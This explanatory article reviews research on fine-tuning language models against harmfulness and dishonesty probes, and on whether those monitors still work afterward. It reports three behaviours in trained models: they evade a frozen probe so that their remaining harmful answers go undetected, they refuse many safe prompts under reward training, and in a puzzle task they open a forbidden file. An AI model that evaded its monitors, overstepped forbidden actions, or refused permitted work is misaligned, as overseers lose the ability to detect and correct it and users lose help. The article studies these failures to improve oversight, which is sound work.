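At the selected steps, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the updated-probe models' responses to harmful prompts. Many responses instead treated the request as a harmless one. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Some responses looked like compliance but contained only placeholders, and others broke down into repetition. Broken text made up a large share of the responses, especially on Mistral, much as it did in rerouted models.

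All of these responses get low harmfulness scores, but they are not equally good. A user who accidentally asks about something dangerous learns nothing from a fajita recipe, and the answer looks normal in the provider's logs. Some responses began with enthusiastic praise for the topic before turning to safer advice, even when the prompt concerned suicide. The objective doesn't distinguish such an answer from a clear refusal as long as the activations satisfy the probe.

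The method worked more cleanly on honesty. The team trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model from 2025, against probes fitted to honest and dishonest answers. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives when asked plainly. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with an updated linear probe, 0.70 with the nonlinear polytope and 0.75 with the linear polytope, while utility stayed close to the original model's. The answers also stayed coherent. For example, when asked to prove that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the trained model answered that it did exist. The gain over the original model is fairly convincing, but 100 prompts are too few to establish differences between probe types with adjacent scores.

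### The original probe after training

To test whether the models could still be monitored, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to them. For harmfulness, the best layer gave an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on held-out answers, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, it gave 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. The new probes also worked on data unrelated to the training set. But a developer with a monitor already in service needs to know whether the old probe still works.

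Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated the harmfulness experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, using the same training data, KL term and layer, and tested the original probe on 1,000 held-out BeaverTails answers. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the probe used in training was frozen or refitted. A new linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. The researchers work at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools and has a commercial interest in using them for training.

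The two papers' findings about the model are therefore consistent, but they come from testing different probes. Harmfulness remains readable in the activations, so a new probe works, but the deployed probe loses accuracy. The claim in the title of Libon and colleagues' paper, that training need not reduce monitorability, holds only if the developer refits the monitor.

The two papers disagree somewhat on how a frozen probe fails. Libon and colleagues plot a shift in the activations over the first five steps. A uniform shift would not change AUROC, but Fel and colleagues also found a large fall in AUROC with a frozen probe, so by update 50 the activations must have changed in some other way as well. The shift may come before those other changes.

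### Changing the text or changing the activations

A training penalty can lower the probe's score in two ways, and Fel and colleagues separate them mathematically. If the model samples an answer y with probability P(y), and C(y) is the probe's cost on that answer, then

gradient of E[C] = E[C(y) × gradient of log P(y)] + E[gradient of C(y)]

The first term changes which answers the model writes. The second changes the activations on an answer without changing its text.

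Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.8 and a penalty of 3, and a safe answer with probability 0.2 and a penalty of 0.5. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5. Fine-tuning can lower it to 1 by reducing the probability of the harmful answer to 0.2, since 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. It can also reach 1 by leaving the probabilities unchanged and reducing the penalty for the harmful answer to 1.125, since 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. The second solution leaves users just as exposed to harmful answers and makes the probe unreliable.

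The probe's score can instead serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, with no gradient passing back through the activations that produced it. This keeps only the first term. Fel and colleagues computed the reward from a harmfulness direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and safe answers. The original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 on Mistral and 0.85 on Llama, whether they took the activations from a frozen copy of the base model or from the model in training. It also kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 when the reward came from a probe of the same kind. The frozen copy was therefore not needed to preserve the probe, at least over 50 updates.

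A control experiment supports this explanation. It added the hinge loss, with its gradient through the activations, to a method that trained through the model's output probabilities. This lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

The reward also reduced harmfulness more, but it led to more refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the selected models, which had to keep 95% of the original utility and answer at least 80% of safe prompts from XSTest.

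| | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | Safe prompts answered, Mistral | Safe prompts answered, Llama | Original probe's AUROC, Mistral | Original probe's AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.71 | 98% | 98% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gradient through an updated probe | 0.16 | 0.19 | 98% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Reward from the frozen base model | 0.01 | 0.01 | 80% | 86% | 0.84 | 0.85 |

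On safe prompts not used in the selection, the reward-trained models answered 67% and 81%, compared with 91% and 89% for the starting models. Their lower harmfulness must therefore come partly from answering less often.

The refitted-probe method can also stop models from answering safe prompts. Libon and colleagues report refusals on at most 6% of safe XSTest prompts. When Fel and colleagues ran the method at its original strength for 50 updates, harmfulness fell to between 0.05 and 0.07, but the models answered only 36% to 52% of safe prompts. Libon and colleagues tested selected earlier steps and counted refusals, which may miss evasive or broken answers. Developers should count useful answers to safe prompts, because these models can fail without refusing.

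The original probe also lost accuracy in an experiment that did not involve harmfulness. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle whose answer was in a file that the model was forbidden to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100%. Penalties based on internal scores nearly eliminated this and improved honest solving. When the gradient passed through the score, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 over 150 updates. When the gradient did not pass through the score, accuracy fell only to between 0.87 and 0.90. A refitted probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case. These results average three runs, while the harmfulness results come from one run per setting.

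### Longer training

In a longer run on Mistral, with 400 updates through the probe instead of 50, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. A small neural network scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the linear probes, and the gap was about the same on models trained without any harm penalty, so there was little sign that harmfulness had moved into a form that linear probes miss.

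Computing the reward from the frozen base model's activations kept the original probe working much longer, with an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral after 400 updates and 0.86 on Llama after 1,000. The policy cannot change the frozen model, but it can still write text that scores well. By the end of these updates, the answers to harmful prompts had turned into long moralising passages or strings of refusal phrases, and Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts and Llama only 58%.

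### Recalibrating a monitor

After a model changes, its developer can reset the probe's threshold, refit the probe's weights, or replace the probe with a nonlinear one. Resetting the threshold cannot reverse the fall in AUROC that Fel and colleagues measured. That requires new weights, which the developer fits by running labelled harmful and benign examples through the new model.

AUROC understates how much recall the stale probe loses at a low false-positive rate. If harmful and benign scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the original probe's AUROC of 0.87 corresponds to a recall of about 23% at 1% false positives. The stale probe's 0.58 to 0.64 corresponds to only 2% to 3%, and the refitted probe's 0.84 to 0.86 corresponds to 18% to 21%. Refitting therefore restores most of the lost recall, but under this assumption even the original probe was too weak to be a commercial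 model's only safeguard. Deployed systems use more elaborate probes, and nobody has reported how fast those decay under this kind of training.

A stale probe is hard to notice in ordinary traffic, because the alarm rate falls both when the model behaves better and when the probe stops working. During training against a frozen probe, the loss fell as if training were succeeding, but the model kept complying with harmful requests. Developers need to run a fixed set of labelled examples through each new version of the model to distinguish a drop in the probe's recall from a change in the model's behaviour.

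Two checks that take less work are unreliable. Measuring how far the harmfulness direction has rotated can give a false alarm. Under the frozen-base reward, the direction rotated by about 50 degrees on Mistral, but the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84. A spare probe at another layer offers little protection, because training through the probe at layer 19 damaged original probes from about layer 6 upward. Probes for other properties at those layers may also be damaged, although neither team tested this.

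The most serious gap in both sets of results is that neither team tested its probes on the harmful answers that the trained model still gives. The held-out answers came from an existing dataset, and in some other tests from the base model. Training pushed the model's own completions toward the benign side of a probe, so the harmful answers that remain are likely to be the hardest to detect. A refitted probe with an AUROC of 0.86 on BeaverTails could have much lower recall on them.

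### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Many people in AI safety object to this kind of training on principle. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) applies the title to "training an AI using interpretability techniques". He argues that developers should reserve these techniques, which can show how a model arrives at its output, for oversight and not use them as training signals. An auditor who relies on a probe needs it to be independent of the training being audited.

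*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 description of the mechanism. He wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. The experiments on updated probes fit this description well. Harmfulness fell substantially, and the original probe lost most of its ability to detect the harmfulness that remained.

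In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends such research without claiming that developers should already use these methods on their most capable models. He argues that safety training often has to specify good behaviour that is hard to define from outputs. Internals might show whether a model acted for the right reasons or only because it recognised that someone was watching. He also points out that all training optimises for an imperfect proxy. Developers accept this for a model's behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to forbid it for activations before anyone has measured the effects.

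Nanda regards the loss of an independent test as the strongest objection. He replies in part that interpretability is not yet a proven test. He knows of no lie detector that he trusts, and he considers the uses of interpretability in Anthropic's published safety assessments experimental. This weakens the objection for now, but his reply would be less convincing if the tools improved, as he and most of his critics want. The reply also applies less to misuse probes, which companies already rely on to guard their products.

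He also argues that gradient descent generally lowers the loss in whichever way is easiest. If a model can do well only by defeating the probe, the probe must be extremely robust. If an acceptable alternative behaviour is easy to learn, defeating the probe only has to be harder than learning that alternative. Refitting can help discourage evasion by reducing how much it lowers the loss, as in the uniform shift example. But by the same argument, we should expect more evasion when the unwanted behaviour helps with the task, as it did in the forbidden-file puzzle.

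Nanda is more worried about repeatedly refitted probes than about frozen ones. He thinks a frozen probe can probably be replaced after training, while constant refitting could produce a model whose representations no probe can easily read. He also thinks refitting would probably make the training more effective. In later experiments it did, and so far the problem he worried about has not appeared. New linear probes could still detect harmfulness even when the team had refitted the training probe after every update.

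The worry has some theoretical support. Fel and colleagues trained a small network while repeatedly removing whatever linear direction carried an unwanted feature. When they updated which direction they removed every 20 steps or more, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between updates, and a linear probe could explain at least 90% of the feature's variation. When they updated it every 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe could explain under 2%, but a small neural network could explain 99%, and the network used the feature as before. Removing a direction entirely is more severe than penalising a score, and this experiment ran for 6,000 steps. The result is still a reason not to assume that the reassuring results from 50 updates will hold for a full training run on a much larger model. Fel and colleagues also call whether they will an open question.

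In the discussion under Nanda's essay, Nanda thought that using a probe as a reward was less concerning than passing a gradient through it. Another participant guessed that it would be worse, because a model trained by reinforcement learning might learn to avoid triggering many probes at once, while a gradient through one probe would probably make only that one unreliable. The later results support Nanda's guess at these run lengths. Nanda also expected companies to find the changes to training systems too much trouble unless the gains were large, but the other participant thought the changes would take a few days at most.

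*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes that a company could train on interpretability tools if it ran its safety evaluations on the version of the model from before that training, and released that version as widely as the new one. The first condition keeps the evaluations unaffected by the training, but they then test a different model from the one in use. The second would be a poor fit for harmlessness training, because the older version is the one that complies with harmful requests.

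The post's argument about selection matters more for monitoring. Suppose each round of capability training creates ten unwanted behaviours, a probe detects nine of them, and training removes those nine. After ten rounds, the model has 10 unwanted behaviours instead of 100, but the probe misses all 10, so its recall on the model's actual misbehaviour has fallen from 90% to zero. Its recall on an old labelled dataset could still be 90%, and refitting it to that dataset would not reveal the problem. To find it, the developer needs examples of the remaining misbehaviour from another source, such as human red-teamers or a text monitor that was not used in the training.
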